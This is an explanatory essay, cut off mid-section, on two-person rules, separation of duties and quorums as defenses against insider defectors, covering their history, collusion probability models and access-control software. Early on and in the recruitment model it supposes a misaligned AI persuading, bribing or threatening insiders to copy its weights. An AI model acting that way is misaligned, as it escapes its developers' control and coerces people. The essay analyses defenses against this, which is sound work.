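# Two-Person Rules and Separation of Duties as Defenses Against Lone Human Defectors

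## What the rules require and where they came from

A two-person rule requires two authorized people to be present, or both to consent, before a sensitive act can happen. Armed forces apply it to nuclear weapons, banks to their vaults and casinos to the counting of cash. Its main purpose is to stop a defector, meaning an insider who knowingly uses authorized access against the organization. Fences, passwords and guards do little against defectors, who are already allowed past them. Under a two-person rule, a defector also has to recruit, frighten, fool or get around a second person.

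The same question arises with AI. A misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with its developers' goals, might lack the physical access or authorization to do something that would serve its own goals, such as copying its model weights out of a data center. (Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere.) It might then try to persuade, pay or threaten an insider to do it. A rule that requires two insiders instead of one might make that much harder, or might hardly matter, depending on how the rule works and how it can be bypassed.

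### Four ways to divide an act

The names overlap in ordinary use. In *Two-Person Control*, a history of the practice for the U.S. weapons laboratory Sandia, Pedersen (2017) found that bankers say "segregation of duties" and computer specialists say "separation of duties" where soldiers say "two-person control." It is still useful to distinguish four arrangements, because a defector gets past each of them differently.

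In its strict form, the two-person rule requires two people to take part in the same act at the same time. The standard example is a missile crew, in which two officers share a launch control center and must turn their keys together to launch. Each can see what the other is doing and can refuse to take part.

Banks call their form of the rule dual control, or the four-eyes principle. Two people hold separate keys, codes or approval rights. If a vault has two combinations, for example, one employee knows the first and a colleague knows the second. Neither has to watch the other, but the protection ends once anyone learns both combinations.

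Separation of duties divides a process into steps so that no one person may perform all of them. For example, one clerk enters a payment and another approves it, possibly later and in a different office. In a 2010 report cited by Pedersen, the consulting firm Ernst & Young described the idea as a limit on access, under which no individual should be able to run a transaction through an entire business process without a check. The weakness is that the approver sees a record of the payment and not the events behind it, so an honest approver will pass a false record that looks right.

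A quorum, or k-of-n rule, lets any k of n authorized people approve an act. The cryptographer Adi Shamir proposed a mathematical version in 1979. It splits a secret, such as a key, into n shares so that any k of them recover it and k − 1 of them reveal nothing. Pedersen's illustration has twenty shares and a threshold of eight. A defector who holds one share needs seven more, while the organization can lose twelve shares and still recover the secret. Under a plain two-key rule, one lost key or one dead keyholder locks everyone out. ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names, uses secret sharing to protect a recovery key for that system's security. The people who hold the shares live around the world, each with one share on a smartcard, and at least five of them must take part to recover the key.

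All four arrangements add a second person, called the second signer here even when that person turns a key instead of signing. The second signer's value depends largely on whether the check is independent, meaning that it is made without knowing or relying on the first person's answer. For example, a check is independent when two clerks count the same drawer separately and then compare totals, but not when a manager glances at a clerk's total and initials it. Some casinos go further and choose the two people from different parts of the organization, or pair a cashier with a state gaming commission official, so that the people who count the money do not share a boss.

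### From gold safes to launch codes

Popular accounts date the two-person rule to the Cold War and its missile silos. Pedersen's documents take it back to the middle of the nineteenth century at the latest. (He also mentions older relatives, such as the two chief magistrates of the early Roman Republic, but those divided political power and did not guard a thing.)

In 1855 the South-Eastern Railway Company carried gold worth £12,000 from London toward Paris for three firms. The gold travelled in safes with two locks, each with a different key. The company kept the keys at the London and Folkestone ends of the line, so that nobody on the train could open the safes. When bank officials in Boulogne weighed the boxes, one was about forty pounds too light and the other two were slightly too heavy. Nobody solved the theft until sixteen months later, when a career criminal confessed to get revenge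 on an accomplice. A contact inside the railway had given him a wax impression of the London key. He had made his own impression of the Folkestone key, which an employee kept in an unlocked cupboard.

Both locks worked as their makers intended. The thief got one key through an insider's help and the other through carelessness, and once he had both, the second lock added no protection. According to an 1859 account, the railway company had given three people complete sets of both keys. If so, any of the three could have opened the safes alone.

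The practice next appeared in American safe-deposit companies, which were as concerned about liability as about theft. The first opened in New York in 1865 and promised renters complete control of their own boxes. In an 1878 case, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held a safe-deposit company responsible after somebody with a key emptied a customer's box. Opening that box at night took two keys, one for the vault and one for the box, but during business hours the vault stood open and the customer's key was enough.

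In September 1904, a committee of the American Bankers' Association suggested procedures for safe-deposit companies. Two people should be present whenever staff opened or closed the vault, and a second person should confirm the hour on the time-lock, a device that keeps the door shut until a set time even if someone dials the right combination. The company should keep no key to a box after renting it out. Attendants should never leave an open vault, and should put a box back only while the renter watched. The committee also complained of attendants who took out and replaced boxes while holding both keys, sometimes out of the renter's sight, which it blamed on courtesy and laziness.

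By 1914, two-key safe-deposit boxes were standard practice for at least one company, according to its own account in a tax dispute that reached the U.S. Supreme Court. The customer and the company had to open a box together, each using a key or combination that the other lacked.

The next record comes almost half a century later. Pedersen found nothing on two-person control of military assets before June 1962, when President Kennedy issued a memorandum on permissive action links, coded locks that keep a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. An attachment by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed what the locks were for. The first item was protection against "an individual psychotic", and the list also included unauthorized use by American or allied forces under stress and seizure by a foreign power. The locks could also divide knowledge between two people. A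 1973 Sandia report describes a procedure for changing a weapon's code in which two men each set half of the new code.

In computing, Shamir's scheme came first, in 1979. Starting with Clark and Wilson in 1987, researchers worked out how separation of duties could apply to data and the people who administer it. Congress tightened financial rules again after Enron and WorldCom collapsed, passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required public companies to get an independent audit of their internal controls.

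Pedersen suspects that the armed forces, casinos and airlines copied two-person control from banks. He bases this on resemblance, since he found no document showing that one industry borrowed from another. None of the eight industries he reviewed appears to have formally assessed whether two-person control suited the threats it faced. He still calls the practice a success story, but his history shows that it was widely adopted, not that it stops defectors.

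### What a designer has to decide

Pedersen reduces the design of such a control to three questions. The first is what threatens the asset, which depends on who wants it and what means they have. A petty thief brings burglary tools and a flimsy cover story, while a state has money, time and national resources. Insiders are also a threat, and the railway seems not to have thought hard enough about its own staff.

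Controls can rely on engineered or human safeguards, and most real systems mix the two. An engineered safeguard, such as a safe that will not open without two combinations, makes evasion physically difficult. A human safeguard is a procedure, and it works only while people follow it. A procedure can do a lot at no cost, as one routine for opening a credit union in the morning shows. The first employee goes in alone, locks the door and looks around while a colleague watches from outside with a phone line open. The first employee then comes out, gives an all-clear sign and goes back in, and the watcher enters only after that. A robber hiding inside would catch only one person, who cannot open the vault, and the other could call the police. This routine depends on keeping the two people apart, whereas the two members of a missile crew need to be close enough to see each other.

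Employers mostly use background checks to keep employees reliable, but there is little evidence that these checks predict much. An executive of the credit bureau TransUnion told Oregon legislators in 2010 that the company had no research showing a statistical correlation between a credit report and the likelihood of fraud. Vetting also raises the problem of who vets the vetters. The historical documents call for honest and prudent employees, but never for employees whom a criminal could not coerce. Vetting for honesty can miss this risk, since a devoted parent with a clean record may pass every check and still hand over a key to save a child.

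### The rule for nuclear weapons

The American rule covers both working on nuclear weapons and launching them. *Nuclear Surety*, a Department of Defense handbook chapter, requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon. Each must have passed a reliability program, know the task, and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized action. Without that last condition, the second person could watch a technician sabotage a warhead and not notice. Reliability screening includes a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of the personnel file, and an interview. Periodic evaluations continue for as long as the person holds the job.

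A no-lone zone is an area where nobody may be alone with a weapon or its critical parts. Under a 2013 U.S. Air Force instruction, a violation occurred when a lone individual in the zone had the chance to tamper, even if that person touched nothing. This made the rule enforceable, since an inspector did not have to prove intent or damage. According to *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, in the online library The President and the Bomb, crews could depart from the rule in an emergency that immediately threatened people or the security of a weapon, but a war exercise did not count as an emergency. The Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) replaced the 2013 instruction and has sections on both no-lone zones and the two-person requirement.

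For the launch itself, regulation and hardware work together (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*). An order to launch a land-based missile goes through the following steps.

1. A coded message reaches the two officers in an underground launch control center. They cannot start without it, because the missiles need a launch code that comes from outside.
2. The officers check that the message is genuine. Knight-Boyle, in *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how they take a sealed card from a safe and compare its codes with those in the order. A photograph from Montana in 2015, in the U.S. Air Force's *MAF life*, shows two locks on the safe that holds the authorization codes, and both officers must unlock it.
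3. Each officer takes one launch key and inserts it in his or her own console. In the older Minuteman II procedure, which the National Park Service describes for a preserved launch center, the commander then read the codes aloud and the deputy verified and repeated them.
4. The officers turn their keys at the same moment. The keyholes of the Minuteman II were 12 feet apart, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*, so no single person could turn both. Crews today must turn a key and three further switches together.
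5. The turn counts as one vote. A missile launches only after two votes from two separate crews, as an officer explains in F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, so that one crew cannot launch on its own.

The last step is a quorum on top of a two-person rule. Five crews share control of a squadron of 50 missiles, and any two crews can launch them. A rogue launch would therefore take at least four officers in two places, and they would still need a valid code from outside. The low threshold also guards against officers disobeying a real order. Knight-Boyle notes that six of the ten officers could refuse and the missiles would still fly. That holds only if the six make up three whole crews, because one refusal in each of four crews would leave a single vote, too few to launch. On a submarine, a launch reportedly takes four people: the captain, the navigation officer,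 the missile officer and the launch control officer.

### The person whom the rule does not bind

These safeguards constrain the people who carry out an order, but not the president who gives it. Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and the law does not require the president to consult anyone or get anyone's consent, even if every adviser objects.

This sole authority arose partly as a safeguard. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, traces it to August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when President Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his explicit authority. The National Security Council wrote the principle into policy in 1948. President Eisenhower then loosened it by giving some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons against a major attack if they could not reach him in time. In January 1961 an adviser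 warned President Kennedy that a subordinate commander facing Russian forces could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative. Later presidents withdrew these permissions step by step, leaving the president as the only person who could order the use of nuclear weapons alone.

The checks that remain at the top concern identity. The president carries a card with a code that he or she uses to prove his or her identity to the command center. The launch crews compare codes to confirm that the message came through the proper channel. A genuine order passes all of these checks, however bad it is, because nobody in the chain has the job of judging whether it is wise.

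The case for this arrangement rests on speed and deterrence. With missiles on the way, a president might have less than ten minutes to decide, and an enemy who knew that two people had to agree could hope to prevent retaliation by killing one of them. General Robert Kehler, a former head of U.S. Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he considered a launch order out of nowhere the most unlikely scenario. Those who share his confidence usually point out that many people between the order and the missile could refuse. Wellerstein is less reassured, with good reason, because refusal is disobedience and no formal procedure provides for it. The secretary of defense mainly advises, and a determined president can bypass him. This gap matters even if the president is sane, because he could still judge poorly in a fast crisis with bellicose advisers in the room.

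### How a rule can fail

The railway's cupboard and the president's authority are two examples from a longer list of ways these rules can fail. The obvious one is collusion, in which people who are supposed to check each other knowingly cooperate to defeat the rule. Honest keyholders can also be coerced. At the Brink's-Mat warehouse in 1983, robbers threatened two guards whom a dishonest colleague had identified for them, and at the Northern Bank in 2004, another gang threatened the families of two officials who held vault keys. A deceived signer approves in good faith after being shown something false. Routine violation is habitual non-compliance without malice, such as signing without reading or leaving a colleague alone, and even missile crews have lapsed into it. In an override, somebody uses rank or emergency powers to set the rule aside. Finally, a defector may reach the same result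 by a route the rule doesn't cover. For example, drug manufacturers post two employees at every movement of an opioid ingredient inside the plant, but a courier then drives the finished medicine to the pharmacy alone.

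## What probability and economic models predict

Collusion is the easiest of these failures to quantify. A second signer stops a defector only if the second signer is not also a defector. The probability of that depends on who chooses the second signer, and it can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### A hundred insiders

Suppose 100 insiders have access to something dangerous, and each independently has a 1% chance of being a defector. Nobody has measured that 1%, so the results illustrate how the risk changes with the form of the rule but don't estimate its size at any real employer.

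If anyone can act alone, a single defector can cause harm. If each of 100 people independently has a 1% chance of being a defector, the chance of at least one defector is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

If each of 100 people independently has a 1% chance of being a defector, the chance of no defectors is about 37% and the chance of at least one is 63%. Under a two-person rule, the act requires two defectors. The chance of exactly one is 100 × 0.01 × 0.99^99, also about 37%, which leaves a 26% chance of two or more. If defectors can find each other and choose to work together, the rule therefore cuts the risk only from 63% to 26%. The chance of exactly two defectors is 18%, so a three-person rule would cut the risk to 8%.

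If the employer locks the same staff into 50 random pairs, the risk is some fifty times lower with the same number of signatures. This is because two particular defectors have only a 1 in 99 chance of landing in the same pair. Any one pair consists of two defectors with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, so the risk across 50 pairs is 1 − 0.9999^50, about 0.5%. The employer loses most of this protection if the person asking for approval can also pick the approver.

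The size of the staff and the share of defectors matter too:

| Staff and chance of defecting | Anyone can act alone | Two defectors who can choose each other | Three defectors who can choose each other | Fixed random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 1% | 63% | 26% | 8% | 0.5% |
| 100 people, 0.1% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.005% |
| 1,000 people, 1% | nearly 100% | 99.95% | 99.7% | 4.9% |

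With a thousand insiders and a 1% defection rate, even requiring three signatures hardly helps if defectors can choose their partners. A large organization therefore gains more from giving fewer people access, or from assigning the pairs itself, than from requiring another signature.

Employers may rotate partners to keep two people from growing too close, but each new pairing gives two defectors another chance to meet. If the employer randomly draws new pairs for each of 250 shifts in a year, the chance that two defectors share at least one shift is about 25%, nearly as high as if they had chosen each other. They would still have to recognize each other, which is a real obstacle because a defector who guesses wrong reveals their intentions to an honest colleague.

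### When colleagues are alike

The 0.5% assumes that one partner's honesty reveals nothing about the other's. If partners tend to be alike, the chance that both are defectors is

P(both defect) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is each person's chance of being a defector, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always turn out the same. With p = 1% and ρ = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00099. The sum, 0.00109, is about eleven times p². Over 50 pairs, the chance that at least one pair consists of two defectors rises from 0.5% to 5.3%.

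A correlation of that size can arise easily. Suppose that nine teams in ten contain no defectors, while in the tenth a grievance gives each member a 10% chance of defecting. The average chance is still 1%. But if partners come from the same team, both defect in 0.1% of pairs (a tenth of 10% × 10%). That is ten times p² and gives a ρ of 0.09.

Correlation also removes much of the benefit of vetting. If partners are independent, cutting p tenfold makes double defection a hundred times less likely. With ρ held at 0.1, the same cut makes it only about eleven times less likely, because nearly all the remaining double defections come from factors the partners share.

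The people in a two-person rule can share a grievance. In June 1984, Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi ordered an army operation against Sikh separatists. Sikh bodyguards remained in her security unit afterwards, and two of them shot her dead that October. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites the failure to remove them as a dramatic example of misplaced trust in a screened elite. Each had presumably looked reliable when he was hired, but the operation that changed one of them exposed the others to the same grievance at the same time.

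A defector who needs a partner will probably ask a friend, who is more likely to agree and less likely to tell anyone. Ideology can draw like-minded people to the same employer before any of them thinks of defecting. Careless hiring can affect everyone hired at the same time. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, cites some evidence, partly from interviews with guards, that the rush to add security after September 11, 2001 weakened vetting or training at some American nuclear plants. A single recruiter can also work on both partners with the same money, threats or arguments, which matters most if the recruiter is an AI system that talks to everyone in the building.

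Nobody appears to have measured ρ among insiders directly. The nearest evidence is how often fraudsters and spies turn out to have had partners.

### Recruiting a partner

So far the defectors existed from the start. A recruiter can also create them, by asking. Suppose the recruiter approaches people one at a time, and that each accepts with probability a, reports the approach with probability r, and otherwise says no and keeps quiet. A silent refusal changes nothing, since the recruiter simply moves on. The first reply that matters is either an acceptance or a report, and it is an acceptance with probability a/(a + r). To win k recruits before exposure, the recruiter needs k acceptances before the first report, which has probability

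(a/(a + r))^k

Suppose each person approached has a 2% chance of agreeing to help (a) and a 20% chance of reporting the approach (r). The chance of winning one recruit before exposure is then 0.02/0.22, or 9.1%. It falls to 0.8% for two recruits and 0.08% for three. Under a two-person rule, an insider who has already decided to defect needs only one recruit, so the 9.1% figure applies. An outsider, or an AI that cannot act physically, needs two, which lowers the chance to 0.8%.

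Reporting matters as much as honesty because the recruiter's chance of success depends only on the ratio of a, the share of people who would accept, to r, the share who would report. If better hiring halves a from 2% to 1%, the chance of getting two recruits falls from 0.8% to 0.2%. Doubling r from 20% to 40% has the same effect. A more honest workforce can even be less secure if few of its members would report an approach. With 1% accepting and 1% reporting, the recruiter gets two people with probability 25%, compared with 1% when 5% accept and 45% report.

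The formula assumes a supply of people that never runs out. This makes little difference when reports are common, because the attempt ends after four or five approaches on average, but it makes a large difference when reports are rare. With 1% accepting and 1% reporting, a recruiter limited to 100 people succeeds 15% of the time, instead of the 25% the formula gives. If nobody ever reports, the formula gives a 100% chance of success, but a recruiter who asks all 100 people finds two willing ones only 26% of the time, the same as before.

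The model also assumes that replies are independent and that the recruiter picks people blindly, which is harder to defend. Real recruiters look for debt, resentment or sympathy before they ask. If careful selection raises acceptance to 20% and lowers reporting to 5%, the chance of winning two recruits before anyone reports rises to 64%. A first recruit can also vouch for the scheme to a friend. But the model can also overstate the recruiter's chances, because someone who stays quiet at first may report months later, after the recruiter has counted the approach as safe.

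Reports also protect people only if someone acts on them. In *Insider threats often ignored*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, Bunn and the political scientist Scott Sagan, who edited a book on insider threats, say the lesson that struck them most was the scale of the missed warning signs. If managers ignore half of all reports, r in the formula falls by half, and the chance that a recruiter in the first example wins over two people rises from 0.8% to 2.8%.

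### Bribing the supervisor

Money is one way to raise a, and most economic research on it starts from a model Jean Tirole published in 1986. An owner hires an agent to do a job and a supervisor to watch the agent. Output is the sum of the agent's effort and his productivity, and the owner sees only the total. An agent who finds the job easy can therefore slack off and claim it was hard. Sometimes the supervisor gets proof of the agent's productivity, which he can hide but cannot forge. If the proof would cost the agent money, the agent has a reason to pay the supervisor to hide it.

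The owner can prevent bribery by paying the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the supervisor would receive from the agent for hiding it. If hiding it is worth $10,000 to the agent, the reward has to be $10,000 when the supervisor would receive the whole bribe, but only $6,000 when keeping the bribe secret uses up 40 cents of each dollar. The owner can also reduce what the agent gains from lying, for example by tying the agent's pay less closely to output. Both remedies cost the owner something, even if nobody ever takes a bribe.

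An agent can bribe a supervisor to stop monitoring, as well as to keep quiet about what monitoring reveals. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended the model to include bribes paid in advance to prevent monitoring. They found that the owner can disregard these bribes if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. For a second signer, this favors quick, usually conclusive checks over long, often inconclusive reviews.

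The extensions differ on how much freedom a supervisor should have. Strict rules leave less to bargain over, but *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) argues that giving middle managers more discretion can prevent collusion between them and line workers, provided that the collusion harms the organization and the parties have different information. In a student term paper, Xiong found that a second supervisor working alongside the first was always worth the cost to the owner, while levels above a supervisor's own supervisor never were. A term paper is weak evidence, but the finding on parallel supervisors fits the arithmetic of the pairs, because a parallel signer is one more person to bribe.

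These models apply well to a purchasing clerk but less well to a saboteur. A large enough reward can persuade an agent who wants money to refuse a bribe, but it cannot easily sway one who acts out of conviction or because someone has threatened their family. If the prize is worth far more than any salary, the reward needed to match it would be absurdly large. Where evidence can be forged, a possibility Tirole's model rules out, a large bounty also gives a signer a motive to frame an honest partner.

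### Whether more people can mean less security

After September 11, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could increase the risk it was supposed to reduce. Engineers add spare parts so that a system survives when one fails, but people, unlike parts, change their behavior when they know they have backup.

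His argument begins with common-mode failure, in which one fault disables everything at once. An aircraft with more engines is less likely to lose all its power, but more likely to have one catch fire and bring down the plane. Farnam Street, a website on decision-making, gives the example of the Fermi reactor, where part of an emergency safety device broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. With guards, the equivalent is an insider, since each added guard may be working for the attackers.

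This matters for two-person rules because filling the second seat often takes more staff. Suppose 50 people could each act alone, and the employer hires 50 more to form pairs. The risk falls from 39% to 26% if defectors can choose each other as partners, and to 0.5% if they cannot. But if an emergency code still lets one person act alone, and the new hires have it too, the risk rises to 63%.

Bunn replied that a larger guard force also makes insiders easier to handle. A small force may have too few people for a two-person rule, while Russia's nuclear weapons guards have enough for a three-person rule. A single traitor is a serious problem when five guards face three attackers, but should make little difference when there are twenty guards.

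Sagan's next mechanism was shirking, the tendency to do less when someone else is there to do it. In his illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the group fails only when every guard fails, two guards at 60% each are 84% effective together, three are 83% effective, four are 76% effective, and six provide no protection. Bunn changed one assumption, multiplying each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every addition instead of subtracting 0.15. The group's effectiveness then rises to about 92% with five guards and declines slowly after that. With a multiplier of 0.95, it approaches 100% and stays there.

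Bunn's version is more plausible, since many sites employ far more than six guards and nobody has seen their protection vanish. But he acknowledged that he, too, had no data on how strong the effect is. He also pointed out that effectiveness can rise with numbers, because some guards at American plants said they would run from an attack they had no hope of beating. He proposed testing this by comparing guard forces of different sizes in mock attacks, though guards are less likely to shirk when they know they are being tested.

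Adding a second guard looks worthwhile even in Sagan's harsh version, where it raises protection from 75% to 84%. Two independent guards would have reached 94%, so shirking removes about half of the benefit. Protection starts to fall when a third guard is added.

Shirking can still matter more than collusion. If an honest signer in the 50 fixed pairs misses a partner's harmful act 10% of the time, the chance that a given pair has one defector who gets past an honest partner is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.2%. That is twenty times the chance that both are defectors. The risk that at least one of the 50 pairs lets a harmful act through rises from 0.5% to 9.9%, even if each defector tries only once. Whether people check this carelessly when someone else is also responsible is a question for experiments.

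The last mechanism was overcompensation, in which managers who feel safer take on more risk. A laboratory might accept a more dangerous project because two people now sign for everything. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* tests all of Sagan's mechanisms in a computer simulation of a generic guard force. The model begins with eight guards where ten are needed, and managers hire whenever they perceive a gap in security.

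Common-mode failure was the only problem that on its own made the system backfire. In the model, managers could properly supervise ten guards, and the chance of infiltration rose twentyfold once the force was 20% larger than that. As the force grew, security improved at first but fell before reaching its target, and managers responded by hiring more guards. Shirking alone was wasteful, because it took about twenty guards to do slightly more than ten attentive ones. It also made the infiltration problem worse. Overcompensation alone did no immediate damage, but it led to a growing number of risky facilities, until even a weak attacker became a threat. Security recovered when managers expanded supervision along with the force.

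These results depend heavily on the models' assumptions. Ghaffarzadegan never lets a guard's effectiveness drop below 55%, so enough hiring always overcomes shirking, whereas Sagan's subtraction lets effectiveness fall to zero. The steep rise in infiltration is also an assumption. The simulation gives employers a good reason to expand supervision as they add staff, but they cannot use it to determine when the danger begins.

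Other replies questioned the comparison with spare parts. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that Sagan had overemphasized the pitfalls, and distinguished failures that trigger one another from failures that share an outside cause. Keeping two signers apart can prevent the second from copying the first one's mistake, but if both would be fooled by the same false screen, they need different sources of information. George Apostolakis, an engineer, doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, because one guard may not be able to do the whole job. Similarly, a missile officer with one key cannot launch alone and so is not a backup for launching. Either officer can refuse alone, however, which has its own drawback.

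### One defector's veto

A rule that requires two people to act also lets either one block the action. For a random pair from the 100 insiders, there is a 0.01% chance that both are defectors and a 1.99% chance that at least one is. Compared with relying on a single person, the rule makes a harmful action a hundred times less likely but roughly doubles the chance that a defector can block a necessary one.

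One person's veto over a missile launch is harmless in the sense that the missile stays in its silo, but a veto over an emergency shutdown can be disastrous. If a chemical plant is overheating and the shutdown takes two keys, one defector can let it burn by refusing to turn a key, and an honest operator's absence can have the same result. The usual solution is to require two people to start something dangerous but only one to stop it. One defector can then stop the plant for no reason, but in most cases that costs money without killing anyone.

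Quorums reduce both risks at once, as the same 1% shows:

| Rule | Chance that defectors can force the act | Chance that defectors can block it |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two can act | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Both of two must act | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Any three of five | 0.001% | 0.001% |

Requiring two out of three people to agree is a sensible default if a wrong act and a missed one are about equally bad. But all three must be reachable in time, which may not be possible in an emergency. It can also be unclear which act is dangerous. Switching off a power station is safe for the station but may endanger a hospital that depends on it, and switching off a security camera is not necessarily safe.

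In nuclear command, this conflict is called the "always/never dilemma", a term Lewis and Tertrais (2019) credit to the political scientist Peter Feaver. The weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never go off otherwise. Sagan describes the same demand on the American military in a passage from his book on nuclear accidents, reproduced in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. The forces had to be effective even after a catastrophic attack, yet never have a serious accident or an unauthorized use. He judged that they had done worse than the public knew, but better than anyone should have expected.

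The two-person rule serves the "never" goal by making a launch without a proper order less likely, as Lewis and Tertrais point out. But it also makes a properly ordered launch somewhat less certain, which weakens the "always" goal, and Wellerstein notes that military commanders sometimes resisted such controls for this reason. The two-crew vote for American missiles reduces part of this problem, because one crew cannot block a launch by refusing.

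Wellerstein suggests that a system requiring two people to agree on a launch order could fall back to one of them under conditions fixed in advance, so that an enemy would gain little by killing the other. This is a good solution against an outside enemy, but it may be a bad one against a defector inside the group, who could gain sole control by getting rid of his partner or by making the others believe that the fallback conditions have been met.

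## What computer systems can enforce

A two-person rule forces a defector to find a partner only if nobody can complete the act alone. Two locks on a vault enforce this mechanically. In a computer system, software has to check each request and block any that lacks a second person's approval.

The British computer scientist Roger Needham pointed out in 1973 that the two-key idea applies to computers. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) included it among eight design principles as "separation of privilege." If a lock needs two keys, they can be held by different people, programs or organizations, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust opens it. The principle is broader than a two-person rule because it covers any access that depends on two conditions. For example, a password plus a code from a phone meets it, even though one defector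 can supply both.

In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney described a version of these controls based on bookkeeping, in a paper comparing military computer security with what businesses needed. The armed forces were mainly concerned with who could read secrets, while businesses needed their records to be accurate. The paper led to a three-day workshop that October, recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

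Clark and Wilson relied on two mechanisms. The first, well-formed transactions, lets users change data only through approved programs that keep the records consistent with each other, such as one that debits one account whenever it credits another. But consistent records can still describe a delivery that never happened, and a computer cannot verify that goods have arrived. The second mechanism, separation of duties, therefore has different people report on different parts of the same event. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, retells Clark and Wilson's example of a purchase in four steps: ordering the goods, checking the invoice against the order, confirming that the goods have arrived, and authorizing payment. When different people perform these steps, a clerk who invents an order needs someone else to confirm the false delivery.

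### Two ways to separate a payment

Suppose Ana and Ben handle payments for a small company. Ana enters them and Ben approves them. Under static separation, nobody may hold both roles, so the software never lets Ana approve anything. A Sybase database manual uses nearly the same example, with a payment requestor and a payment approver. The drawback is that payments stop when Ben is ill, even if a third colleague knows how to enter them, because Ana still can't approve them.

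Under dynamic separation, everyone may enter and approve payments, but the software records who entered each one and blocks that person from approving it. Any two qualified people can then process payments, but more pairs can also collude. If five clerks enter payments and five others approve them, 25 pairs could push through a false payment, compared with 45 if all ten may do either job.

Static separation can fail when someone changes jobs, a weakness that dynamic separation avoids. Li and colleagues imagine that Bob places an order, loses the right to place orders, and then gains the right to authorize payments. He never holds both rights at once, yet he can authorize payment for his own order. To prevent this, the company has to cancel his open orders when he changes jobs, or keep a record of who placed them.

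The word "dynamic" can also mislead software buyers. In the American standard for role-based software, it describes a rule that lets a user hold two conflicting roles but not activate both in one session. Sybase's example is a senior auditor who is also an equipment buyer. Li and colleagues point out that such a user can buy something, log out, log in again as the auditor and finish the job alone. The rule limits the damage from a mistake or a hijacked session, but it does not require a second person to take part.

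Official approval was an equally poor guide to whether a product enforced a sensible policy. In 1990, Nash and Poland examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions and found that it enforced such a policy, including separation of duties. It still failed both the U.S. government's criteria for trusted computers and Clark and Wilson's rules.

### How role rules leave holes

Large employers usually define roles, attach permissions to each role, and assign people to the roles, rather than giving out permissions one by one. Li and colleagues studied whether rules about roles can guarantee that a task requires several people.

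A separation-of-duties policy can set the minimum number of people, k, needed to complete a task. The policy holds if no group of k − 1 users has all the permissions the task requires. With k = 2, nobody can do the whole task alone, and with k = 3, no two people can do it together.

Most software cannot state this goal directly. It offers rules about one person's roles, such as "nobody may belong to both Engineering and Finance." Whether these rules achieve the goal depends on what each role permits. Li and colleagues describe a company with five roles, two of which can place orders. Suppose this company bars anyone in Engineering from also joining Warehouse, Accounting or Finance, and then hires Dana:

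| Role | What it permits | Does Dana have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Placing orders | No |
| Quality | Placing orders | Yes |
| Warehouse | Confirming deliveries | Yes |
| Accounting | Checking invoices | Yes |
| Finance | Authorizing payments | Yes |

Dana satisfies all three rules because she is not in Engineering, yet she can order goods from a friend's shell company, confirm that they arrived, check the invoice and pay it. Perhaps whoever wrote the rules forgot that Quality could place orders, or Quality gained that permission later and nobody revisited the rules.

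A better set of rules stops anyone from holding more than one of the Warehouse, Accounting and Finance roles, and stops anyone in Finance from also holding Engineering or Quality. A purchase then takes at least three people, and nobody can both order and pay. But rules about roles can't help if a single role has every permission the task requires.

With five roles, a careful reader can find the hole by eye, but Li and colleagues proved that the general problem is coNP-complete. Anyone who finds a hole can demonstrate it quickly by naming the roles that one person could combine. But nobody knows a method that can always prove quickly that there is no hole, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The problem is coNP-complete even in its simplest version, where each rule separates one pair of roles and the goal is only to stop one person from doing everything.

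Checking the people themselves is much easier, as long as k is small. For a two-person policy, the software checks whether any one employee has the full set of permissions, which takes 1,000 checks for 1,000 employees. A three-person policy requires checking every pair, which takes 499,500 checks, and a six-person policy requires checking every group of five, which takes more than eight trillion.

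Role rules still have an advantage in daily use. When an employee changes jobs, the software has to check only that employee's roles, and the hard problem has to be solved again only when somebody changes what a role permits. Organizations also usually have far fewer roles than people: one European bank had about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. Programs designed for such logical puzzles solve most real cases quickly. For a two-person policy, though, an employer has little reason to rely on role rules alone, because the direct check is quick enough to run after every change and would have caught Dana.

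### Splitting a key with arithmetic

An administrator can reconfigure software that checks permissions. Secret sharing is harder to get around, because a person with only one share lacks the information needed to act.

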